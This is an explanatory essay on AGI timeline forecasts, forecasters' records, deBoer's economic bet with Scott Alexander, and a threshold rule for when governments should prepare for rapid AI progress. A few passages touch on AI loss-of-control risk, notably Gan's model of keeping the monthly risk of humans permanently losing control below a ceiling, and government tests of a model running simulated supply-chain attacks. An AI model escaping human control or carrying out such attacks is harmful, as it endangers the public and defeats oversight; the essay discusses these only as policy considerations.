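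One test of forecasters is whether their revisions keep going the same way, because a forecaster who can tell that she will move her date later next year ought to move it now. Eli Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Both moved their forecasts earlier again in November. The charge that the dates constantly slip was fair in late 2025, but these forecasters have since moved in both directions.

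Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a bolder forecast in February 2026. He said that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*.

### Predictions of a collapse or a stall

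In August 2024, Gary Marcus wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he expected the collapse "likely before the end of the calendar year". He thought investors would stop funding the technology at the same rate and some companies worth billions might fold, though he didn't expect the technology to disappear. Benjamin Todd estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue more than quadrupled the following year, and investors kept funding them. If the bubble bursts in 2027, Marcus will have been right that it would burst but wrong about the date by more than two years, a larger error than Amodei's appears to be.

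He did better on a list of predictions from March 2024. He expected that by the end of that year, several companies would have models about as good as GPT-4, they would be in a price war, and GPT-5 would be either unreleased or disappointing. Most of this happened, although OpenAI's first reasoning model was a bigger advance than he had allowed for. Other forecasts of a stall can't be scored. In his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, for example, he didn't say what AI would still be unable to do by a given year.

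Forecasters who wrote down probabilities are easier to judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is biased, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), a later paper from the institute, concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

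The skeptics' record looks much better on the economy. Anyone who said in early 2025 that American growth and unemployment would look ordinary in spring 2026 was right. So far, people who expected rapid progress have been more accurate than those who expected slow change about what AI can do, but less accurate about its effects on jobs and growth. We can't predict from benchmark scores how long this pattern will last.

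### How the wording of a question changes the answer

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

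An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the researchers' answers about tasks and about occupations differed by 69 years. People asked about occupations may picture a particular nurse or judge and think of all the obstacles. People also tend to give earlier dates in such surveys when asked for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening than when asked how likely it is by a given year.

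Answers can also shift quickly. The median date for "every task" moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys the same group ran a year apart. ChatGPT's release between the surveys may explain part of the change. Still, a single survey's median is a poor basis for a plan that depends on whether AGI comes in 2047 or 2060.

Two Metaculus questions show the same effect. One is about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a college entrance exam and a pronoun test, and play an old Atari game. The other adds robotics and much harder tests. In late July 2026, the forecasts for the two questions were four years apart.

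| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | 2027 | |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (25% by 2027, 75% by 2045) | No nuclear war or similar catastrophe, and no international pause |
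| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | Happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | Happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science |

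Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, siding with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. His 25% chance by 2027 allows for AI speeding up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. His 25% chance for dates after 2045 includes a simple allowance for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". He wrote before METR's November report on Anthropic, so his figures don't reflect it.

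### Whether AI experts are good at forecasting AI

Building AI systems and predicting their progress are different skills. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027, though many of them wrote such code every week. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do it, they said 2025. On the Olympiad question, expertise helped a little, since the experts' forecast of 8.6% was closer to the truth than the other group's 2.3%, but both groups thought the result very unlikely.

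Forecasters usually improve by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong. Nobody has had that practice with AGI, which can arrive only once. AI systems that make forecasts have the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best of these systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how quickly their accuracy falls on less familiar ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. When AGI will arrive is a very unfamiliar question, so a good record on elections is only weak support for a person's or an AI system's answer to it.

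Schubert discounts surveys of economists because the respondents haven't considered the question for long. The same may be true of AI researchers, since people who had thought hard about full automation would surely have noticed that AI Impacts' two questions were nearly the same.

Skeptics can reply that the people who have thought about AGI for years are a biased sample. Someone who concludes that AGI is sixty years away will probably work on something else, so the specialists who remain disproportionately think it is near. Some also work for AI companies. Superforecasters made their reputations on other subjects and mostly have no such stake, and their median forecast for AGI is 2047.

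Benchmark results so far support Schubert. The forecasters with short timelines whom Rob Wiblin cites were about right for 2025, while the median forecast from the institute's experts was too low. But Schubert was discussing economists' forecasts of growth, and those haven't been wrong yet.

### DeBoer's offer

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, Freddie deBoer says he won't take any extreme claim about AI seriously until somebody can show him the effects. This rule would have kept him from believing many wrong predictions, but it would also make him late to accept every correct one, which is a serious drawback if preparation takes years.

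In February 2026 he offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay basically "normal" for three years. He chose the economy because official statistics are harder to argue about than "AGI". He listed 17 conditions and said that all of them had to be true on 14 February 2029, or he would lose. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the list. Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money, and the price of a share shows roughly how likely traders think an outcome is. A second page, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, has a separate price for each condition. These are the main ones:

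| Measure | DeBoer needs | Price, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower | 89% |
| Real GDP | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Labour productivity | Growth of no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over three years | 78% |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Jobs in professional and business services | A fall of no more than 35% | 87% |
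| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | A fall of no more than 45% | 85% |
| Jobs in any single occupational category | No category loses half or more | 71% |
| Top 1%'s share of income | Below 35% | 85% |

The other nine cover such things as inflation, profit margins, wages and the value of a college degree.

Many people told deBoer that these bounds were far too wide. He would still win on GDP if it grew by 10% a year for three years, far faster than any large rich economy has grown in recent decades, and on unemployment if it reached 17%. He answered in the comments under Kling's *AI and the Economy* that unemployment had hit 15% only about five years earlier, during the pandemic, and that he had found it hard to set bounds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't break. That is a sensible reason for wide bounds, but with bounds this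 wide he could win even during an upheaval that most people would call a revolution.

Alexander declined the three-year version. In the reply that Precariat Musings quotes, he said his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s", that effects this large might take a few more years, and that he would accept the same bet for 2036. The two hadn't agreed on terms when deBoer gave an interview about the bet later that month.

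TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarises that interview, in which deBoer accused AI's boosters of making an extravagant claim and then retreating to a milder one when challenged. The accusation doesn't fit Alexander well, because he had said in 2025 that his timelines were longer than the scenario's. At even stakes, anyone who thinks the bounds have less than a 50% chance of breaking by 2029 should turn the bet down, so a person could put that chance at 20%, be extremely worried, and still refuse.

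The same summary overstates Amodei's prediction by saying he expects half of all jobs to vanish within a couple of years. He told *Axios* in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Most of that range is below deBoer's limit of 18%, so Amodei could be right about unemployment without deBoer losing the bet.

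Alexander's counter-offer was bolder than it looks. In the scenario he later described as most likely, AI automates more than half of jobs only by the late 2030s, and GDP starts growing much faster at about the same time or afterwards. An even bet ending in 2036 would favour him only if some of the 17 bounds broke well before these changes. That is plausible, because deBoer could lose in so many ways.

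### Seventeen conditions at once

On 23 February 2026 Manifold's traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. At first sight this seems hard to square with the prices of the separate conditions, most of which were close to 90% in April. If 17 conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9^17 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Multiplying the actual April prices gives only about 8%.

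But economic measures aren't independent. A depression would raise unemployment, shrink GDP and lower stock prices together, and a sudden boom would push several other measures past their limits. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an upheaval that makes every condition fail, and that otherwise each condition has an independent 2.5% chance of failing. Each condition then holds about 90% of the time, and all 17 hold about 60% of the time. A price near 60% therefore implies that traders expect the conditions mostly to hold or fail together.

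The overall price shouldn't be higher than the price of the least likely condition, the clause about occupations, which was at 71%. That clause is also the vaguest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into about two dozen broad groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and Manifold's users disagree about which of the two deBoer meant. Losing half of all office and administrative jobs in three years would be a national emergency, but today's AI could eliminate half of all jobs for interpreters and translators in that time and most people might not notice. The economist Arnold Kling thinks deBoer may have been rash to include the clause.

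These prices may be somewhat unreliable because few people will tie up even play money for three years to correct a small error, so unlikely outcomes can stay overpriced. One Manifold trader, an automated account running on Claude Opus 4.6, estimated deBoer's actual chance at 85% to 90%.

Another market suggests the same thing. In *Markets by Scott Alexander*, Alexander asks whether by 2028 there will be a visible break in the trend of US GDP, unemployment or productivity that most economists attribute directly to AI. In June 2026 the price was 42%. DeBoer's bounds are wide enough that he could win his bet despite a visible break, yet traders put his chance of losing almost as high, at 39%. Either they expect any break to be huge, or a good part of that 39% comes from wars, pandemics and translators.

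### What a win or a loss would show

If deBoer wins, AI will not have transformed the American economy by early 2029. That would be strong evidence against Suleyman's forecast, which would already have failed by then, and against anyone who expects AGI to arrive in 2027 and transform the economy within a year or so. It would be very weak evidence against Alexander's view, because his median for AGI is 2034 and he gives only a 25% chance that companies will put AI into half of knowledge-work jobs less than three years after AGI.

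If he loses, people will need to check which bound was broken and why. A loss caused by a financial crash would not be evidence about AGI. Productivity growth of 9% in a year without a preceding slump would be very strong evidence that something new was happening, since productivity grew 2.7% in 2025 and an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to TBPN Digest.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will exist by February 2029. She gives deBoer a 50% chance of winning his bet if it does, because companies may not have adopted it yet, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If she then learned only that he had won, she should lower her estimate for AGI to about 6%, and if she learned only that he had lost, she should raise it to about 36%. A loss would change her estimate much more than a win, but on her assumptions AGI still probably wouldn't be the cause of the loss.

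Kling gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but he expects many or all of the bounds to be broken within six or eight years and isn't at all persuaded by deBoer's skepticism. The result of the bet may therefore settle little, since two people can back the same side and want governments to do opposite things.

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that somebody could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that they mostly advised him to buy, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. They fear extinction because they expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is also a reason to own shares in the companies involved. The success of their advice is some evidence that they understood the industry's growth earlier than most. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Nvidia's shares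 would have risen whether its customers' spending led to AGI or only to very good programming tools, and people tend to remember the tips that worked.

### A twenty-year bet

A longer deadline avoids some of these problems. Bryan Caplan, an economist who expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did, describes a bet of this kind in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

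To quadruple in twenty years, output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year, compared with something like 3% in recent decades. Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period. He included the lower bound because he thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse. (If it is for worse, collecting the money could be difficult.)

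Karnofsky stands to win five times what he risks, so the bet is worth taking for him if he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in six, and for Caplan if he thinks Karnofsky's chance is lower than that. Karnofsky could believe that his side will probably lose and still be right to bet, so these terms reflect the real disagreement better than an even bet would. The terms also rely less on official statistics, because Caplan has promised to count anything AI systems build in outer space, even if nobody on Earth buys or sells it. Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan judge the bet.

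## Comparing the two errors: how likely must rapid progress be before preparing pays?

A government deciding whether to prepare for rapid AI progress is in a similar position to Karnofsky in his bet with Caplan. Preparing can make sense even if the government thinks rapid progress is unlikely, depending on how much being ready would help if it happened and how much the preparation would waste if it didn't.

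### The threshold

Let p be the probability of rapid progress in whatever period matters for the decision. B is the net benefit of having prepared if rapid progress comes, after subtracting what the preparation cost. K is the net cost of having prepared if it doesn't come. The government gains B with probability p and loses K with probability 1 − p, so on average preparing pays when

pB > (1 − p)K

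Moving every term that contains p to one side turns this into

p > K / (K + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold. In Karnofsky's bet K is 1 and B is 5, which gives one in six.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule into medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that it gives how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Here B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and K is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme cases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

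Meteorologists have an even simpler version. If someone can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L, they should pay whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds C/L, according to *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting. Two people can therefore rightly respond differently to the same forecast. If the chance of rain is 10%, people whose ratio is below 10% should protect themselves and everyone else should not, according to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015).

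### Four measures and three officials

Suppose a labour ministry wants to prepare for AI suddenly taking over much of office work. It could write and test a plan for paying unemployment benefits to a million extra people at short notice. This costs $10 million and would save $100 million if the job losses came, so K is $10 million, B is $90 million, and the threshold is 10%. It could also retrain office workers for other trades. This costs $2 billion, all of it wasted if their jobs are safe, and brings a net gain of $2 billion if they aren't. B equals K, so the threshold is 50%.

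The table adds a very cheap monthly survey of employers and a proposal to close accountancy courses, which resembles Hinton's advice about radiologists. All the figures are invented. The last three columns give the average gain or loss, in millions of dollars, as estimated by officials who put the chance of rapid progress at 5%, 25% and 70%.

| Measure | K | B | Threshold | At 5% | At 25% | At 70% |
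|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of employers | 1 | 49 | 2% | +1.5 | +11.5 | +34 |
| Emergency payment plan | 10 | 90 | 10% | −5 | +15 | +60 |
| Retraining | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | −1,800 | −1,000 | +800 |
| Closing accountancy courses | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | −8,500 | −6,500 | −2,000 |

All three officials should approve the survey and refuse to close the courses, even though their estimates of the probability of rapid progress range from 5% to 70%. The officials at 5% and 25% disagree only about the payment plan, and those at 25% and 70% disagree only about retraining. In general, two people who accept the same costs and benefits disagree only about measures whose thresholds lie between their probabilities.

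An official who dismisses rapid progress altogether would reject even the survey.

### Measures that take years

A ministry planning a measure that takes eight years needs to estimate the chance that AGI arrives within eight years. A two-year forecast is of little use, because by the time AGI looked two years away, the ministry would be six years too late to begin. If the chance of AGI within eight years is negligible, the ministry can safely start later. If it is substantial, even a measure begun today may not be finished in time, and each year of delay makes that more likely.

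Scott Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, so on his forecast an eight-year project started at the end of 2026 would have an even chance of finishing too late. Whether that is a reason to hurry or to give up depends on how useful the project is when partly finished. A corps of AI inspectors could start with a few people and grow, so it would be somewhat useful if AGI came in 2030. A new power station for emergency services would be useless until it was finished, so for a measure like that, p should include only the chance that AGI arrives after completion.

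Putting off the work for two years would mean it isn't finished in time if AGI arrives between 2034 and 2036. Alexander spreads another 25 percentage points of probability over the eleven years to 2045, so those two years account for about 4.5 points. If the finished measure would save $1 billion, the delay costs about $45 million on average, and delaying makes sense only if it saves more than that.

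Long lead times also narrow the disagreement between skeptics and believers. If a skeptic expects AGI in about ten years and agrees with Marcus that treaties tend to take a decade, they have little reason to put off the negotiations.

### Measures that may not work

So far every measure has worked perfectly. Suppose instead that the payment plan has only a probability e of working when the ministry needs it. It still costs C, and if it works it saves G, so it pays when

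p > C / (eG)

With C at $10 million and G at $100 million, a plan that works half the time has a threshold of 20%. The official who puts the probability of rapid progress at 25% should still approve it, but someone at 15%, who would have approved a plan certain to work, should refuse. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) also addresses the reverse question in medicine, which is how likely a treatment must be to succeed, given the probability of the disease. For the payment plan, the official at 25% needs a success rate of at least 40%, while the one at 70% needs about 14%.

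The success rate may matter most for proposals to slow AI down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of humans permanently losing control of AI below a ceiling and to keep AI development from falling more than a year behind schedule. In his example, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which requires halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes nearly three months even if a company devotes all its computing power to it, so the research needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If the research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

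Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. His other figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the problem but shouldn't be used as estimates. The main point doesn't depend on these figures. Someone could be certain that AGI is near and dangerous and still oppose a pause because they doubt that researchers would learn enough during it.

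### Waiting for evidence

The ministry could also wait. Suppose that in a year it will know for certain whether rapid progress is coming, but that starting late will lose a share f of the benefit. If it waits, it gains (1 − f)B with probability p and loses nothing otherwise. Acting now is better only if

p > K / (K + fB)

If a year's delay loses a quarter of the benefit, the payment plan's threshold rises from 10% to about 31%, and retraining's from 50% to 80%. The officials who put the chance of rapid progress at 25% and 70% should then both wait on measures they would otherwise have approved. If the delay loses the whole benefit, f is 1 and the thresholds are again 10% and 50%.

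The calculation assumes that the evidence will settle the matter. Etzioni, who expects early warning signs ("canaries"), could accept that assumption, but not Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky is right, the ministry would lose part of the benefit over the year and learn little. METR's report on Anthropic changed many forecasts but did not end the argument, so the truth is probably somewhere between their two views.

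Evidence is also worth gathering only if it could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, derives two thresholds for a doctor who could order a test. She should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth its costs and risks only between the two. Similarly, an official who gives rapid progress a 5% chance shouldn't commission an expensive study to decide about retraining unless its results could plausibly raise her estimate to 50%.

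There is often a middle option between waiting and committing fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, compares full deployment with waiting and with a small pilot. Money spent on full deployment can't be recovered, so a company should usually want more than a slightly positive expected return before committing. A company that waits keeps its freedom to choose but learns nothing about its own operations, whereas a pilot lets it keep that freedom and learn at a limited cost. The ministry could likewise retrain 2,000 people to find out what goes wrong, and then expand the programme faster if rapid progress came.

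The value of waiting applies to building AI as well as to preparing for it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish between learning about a technology by expanding it and learning about it as time passes. In their model nobody can undo an expansion, so going slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. They prove that a cap on the speed of expansion, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways a company might learn and a wide range of things it might want. Their model has no rival who benefits from the delay, which limits how far its results apply to AI. Still, someone who wants to wait for evidence before preparing should explain why building AI shouldn't wait too.

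### "Nobody can know"

Some people refuse to give a probability because they think the future of AI is too uncertain. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander describes a bad argument that often follows, which is that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

He was replying to an essay by Tyler Cowen, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and concluded that people should go ahead with AI.

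Alexander considers three ways to get from that uncertainty to a low risk. The first is that inventions have rarely threatened humanity, so the base rate is low. He replies that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which would make the base rate close to 100%. The second is that human extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so it has about a 1% chance. But the outcomes on such a list need not be equally likely, and a longer list would make any risk look smaller. The third is that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. He compares this to early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

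These replies succeed, but Alexander's alternative has a similar flaw. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But someone who knows nothing about when AGI will arrive can't give 50% each to the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s, because the total would exceed 100%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, whether reassuring or alarming. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* made the more modest point that radical uncertainty about AI's safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

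For the ministry, "nobody knows" justifies rejecting the payment plan only if it means the chance is below 10%. Alexander asks whether Cowen's "distant possibility" means 33%, 5% or 1%, which would lead to different decisions.

Cowen's historical examples do support a different argument, that detailed preparations may fail when the future is deeply uncertain. If nobody in 1450 could have foreseen what printing would do, nobody could have made a useful plan for it either. If detailed preparations are likely to fail, rapid progress would have to be more probable before they were worthwhile. Deep uncertainty is a much weaker objection to measures that would help in many different futures, such as the survey or a financial reserve.

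### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

If B is large enough, the threshold is close to zero. If somebody claims that spending $1 million could bring a benefit worth a trillion times as much, the threshold is about one in a trillion, and it's hard to be sure that any claim is less likely than that. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God.

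*Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why ignoring every probability below some cut-off doesn't work well. A risk of one in a hundred per century is also one in 5.2 billion per minute, so whether it falls below the cut-off may depend on how somebody describes it. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) instead proposes a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection that Pascal forgot about the other gods who might exist. The mugger's offer is vivid, but refusing it might bring other, equally unlikely rewards.

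None of this bears much on a 10% chance. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50% when asked how likely humanity is to die out within ten years. The writer's guess is about 1%, and the essay points out that people reason about 1% chances all the time. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* adds that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either, since at a 10% chance the payment plan breaks even by saving $100 million.

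A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thinks it misses the critics' real objection, which concerns the tiny probability that the future will hold septillions of people. Some advocates use that number to argue that reducing extinction risk outweighs everything else. This is a fair objection to that particular argument. A simple way to avoid it is to calculate B only for people alive today and see whether the measure is still worthwhile.

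Even when a disaster is likely, the chance that a given action will prevent it can be tiny. Thornley (2026) gives an example in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. God will flip a coin to send everybody to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that paying will prevent it is practically nil. The relevant probability is that the action will make a difference, which is p multiplied by e. Thornley thinks one person's chance of averting an AI disaster is high enough that trying isn't a Pascal's mugging, since nearly everybody is a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But someone who can reach powerful people may not be able to change their minds, and an attempt to prevent disaster may also cause one, as someone notes in *Is voting a Pascal's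 mugging?*, a discussion of Thornley's post. A government has a much better chance of making a difference, because it can carry out its own plans.

### Guessing the costs and benefits

B, K and p are all guesses. Even in weather forecasting, where forecasters practise daily and soon see the results, *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) found no decision task for which anybody had written down the losses from each error, and had to invent plausible ones. Medicine has a similar problem. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, many guidelines treat a 30% risk of another blood clot within five years as high and 3% as low, but nobody has made clear how these cut-offs were chosen.

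The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to K, and a rough range for that ratio is often enough. If a measure's benefit is between three and thirty times its cost, the threshold lies between about 3% and 25%. Anywhere in that range, an official who puts the chance of rapid progress at 70% should approve the measure, and one who puts it at 1% should reject it. Only someone in between, such as the skeptic at 5%, needs a better estimate of the ratio.

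The range should include unlikely extremes, because the rule depends on the average benefit and not the typical one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that B equals K and a 10% chance that it is a hundred times as large. A planner who considers only the typical case will set the threshold at 50%. The average benefit is 10.9 times K, and this puts the threshold at about 8%. The same is true of costs, which can be far higher than expected if a measure goes badly wrong. (How large each error might really be is a question for evidence about particular policies.)

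People who agree on the outcomes can still weigh them differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a number for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If she minds the harms of treatment twice as much, her threshold for treatment doubles. Similarly, someone who particularly fears government overreach could accept another person's forecast and still require a much higher probability before supporting emergency powers.

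### When a forecast changes the outcome

The rule also assumes that p stays the same whatever the government does. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the ordinary formula fails in medicine when a treatment prevents the event that defines the disease. Warnings about AI can raise a similar problem, because a government that believes AGI is near might slow companies down or pour money into beating a rival to it.

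Suppose sudden job losses would cost the ministry $400 million, or $300 million with the payment plan in place. If the chance of rapid progress is 25%, the expected cost is $100 million without the plan and $85 million with it, including $10 million for the plan. But if announcing the plan raised the chance of rapid progress to 30%, the expected cost with the plan would also be $100 million.

The objection that preparing could speed up AI research is serious for measures like a president announcing a national race to AGI, which probably would speed it up. A benefits plan is very unlikely to have that effect. Forecasts are also harder to grade when people act on them, because a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicted will look like a false alarm.

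### Precaution on both sides

Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The threshold rule supports this version of the precautionary principle, since a measure can be worth taking at a probability of 10% or even 2%. The words "cost-effective" matter because they keep K in the calculation.

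*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* goes further, arguing that uncertainty about whether a technology will wipe out humanity justifies heavy-handed regulation. It compares people who want to wait for proof to those who once resisted action on acid rain and the ozone layer. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show which regulations are worth having, because severe measures can also do irreversible harm. If a country closes its accountancy courses because of a forecast that proves wrong, it can't quickly produce the accountants it failed to train. Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, and patients can die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find.

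A pause may not be safe even while it lasts. Gan separates the danger of creating a more capable model from the danger of having the existing one in use. Stopping development temporarily removes the first danger, but the second accumulates every month. Slowing development instead spreads the same advances over more months, which adds to the danger from models in use unless researchers use the time to make them safer.

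In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Irreversibility can therefore count for or against acting early. It raises how likely rapid progress must be to justify a drastic measure that nobody can undo, and lowers it for a modest measure that prevents a permanent loss.

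### Arguing from 10% and acting as if it were 90%

Some skeptics think that believers use low thresholds dishonestly. One reader of Alexander's blog complained that when people question the case for AGI, its supporters fall back on saying that even a 10% or 25% chance is too high to ignore. He says they otherwise behave as if AGI were nearly certain: they interrupt political discussions to say that superintelligence will make politics irrelevant, move money from starving children to AI research, and encourage others to give up artistic projects. He would be far more sympathetic if people who put the chance of AGI at 25% also took the 75% chance of no AGI into account in how they live.

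Another reader answered that these are often different people with different forecasts. Someone who believes the chance is 90% can honestly argue from "at least 10%" if 10% is enough to justify the policy, because a weaker premise is easier to accept. Anyone who accepts the 10% figure should support the policies it justifies, even if some believers behave badly.

The skeptic replied that one could excuse any such retreat this way, and that support for the modest claim often ends up helping people who hold the extreme one. He would back precautions that treated AGI as an unlikely catastrophe, but he would not take money from hungry children to guard against it. This is a reasonable worry about movements, where supporters can't always control how others use their support. It is less of a problem with a specific measure, because somebody can vote for the payment plan at 10% and against retraining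 at the same meeting.

Thresholds also help identify who is being inconsistent. Someone who puts the chance at 25% but tells a friend to abandon her novel is giving advice that makes sense only if AGI is very likely and would make the novel pointless. Working full-time on AI safety at 25% isn't inconsistent in the same way, just as a society can employ full-time firefighters without expecting most houses to burn down. The same goes for donations, because their value depends on how much good the next dollar would do as well as how likely the danger is. A donor who gives everything to AI research because of a 25% risk may be right, but she has to defend that choice by comparing it with what the money would do for the children.

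## What a missed warning and a false alarm would each cost

How likely rapid AI progress must be to justify preparing for it depends on the harm that a missed warning and a false alarm would each do. People often overstate both. The harm from a missed warning is only what preparation would have prevented. If AI took over half of office work in 2029, many people would lose their jobs even in a country that had spent years getting ready, so dismissing the forecast wouldn't have caused those losses. Likewise, a false alarm is responsible only for the harm from actions people took because of it, which excludes the effects of a law that a parliament would have passed anyway.

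### What takes years to prepare

The European Union's AI Act is an example of how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act became law in 2024, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date is six years and eight months after the proposal. A government that started at the end of 2026 and took as long would finish in the summer of 2033, shortly before Scott Alexander's median date for AGI and well after the dates the AI Futures Project now gives.

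Parliaments can pass emergency laws in days, but enforcing them takes inspectors who understand how companies train and test models, and the people who understand this best can usually earn far more at the companies. Britain began building a team in 2023. By September 2026, its AI Security Institute could test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A country that had only just started hiring would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what the model could do.

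Support for displaced workers depends on states' computer systems as well as on money. In spring 2020 the US Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. States can't replace such systems in a few weeks, so if job losses came suddenly in 2029, states would have to use the systems they had at the time.

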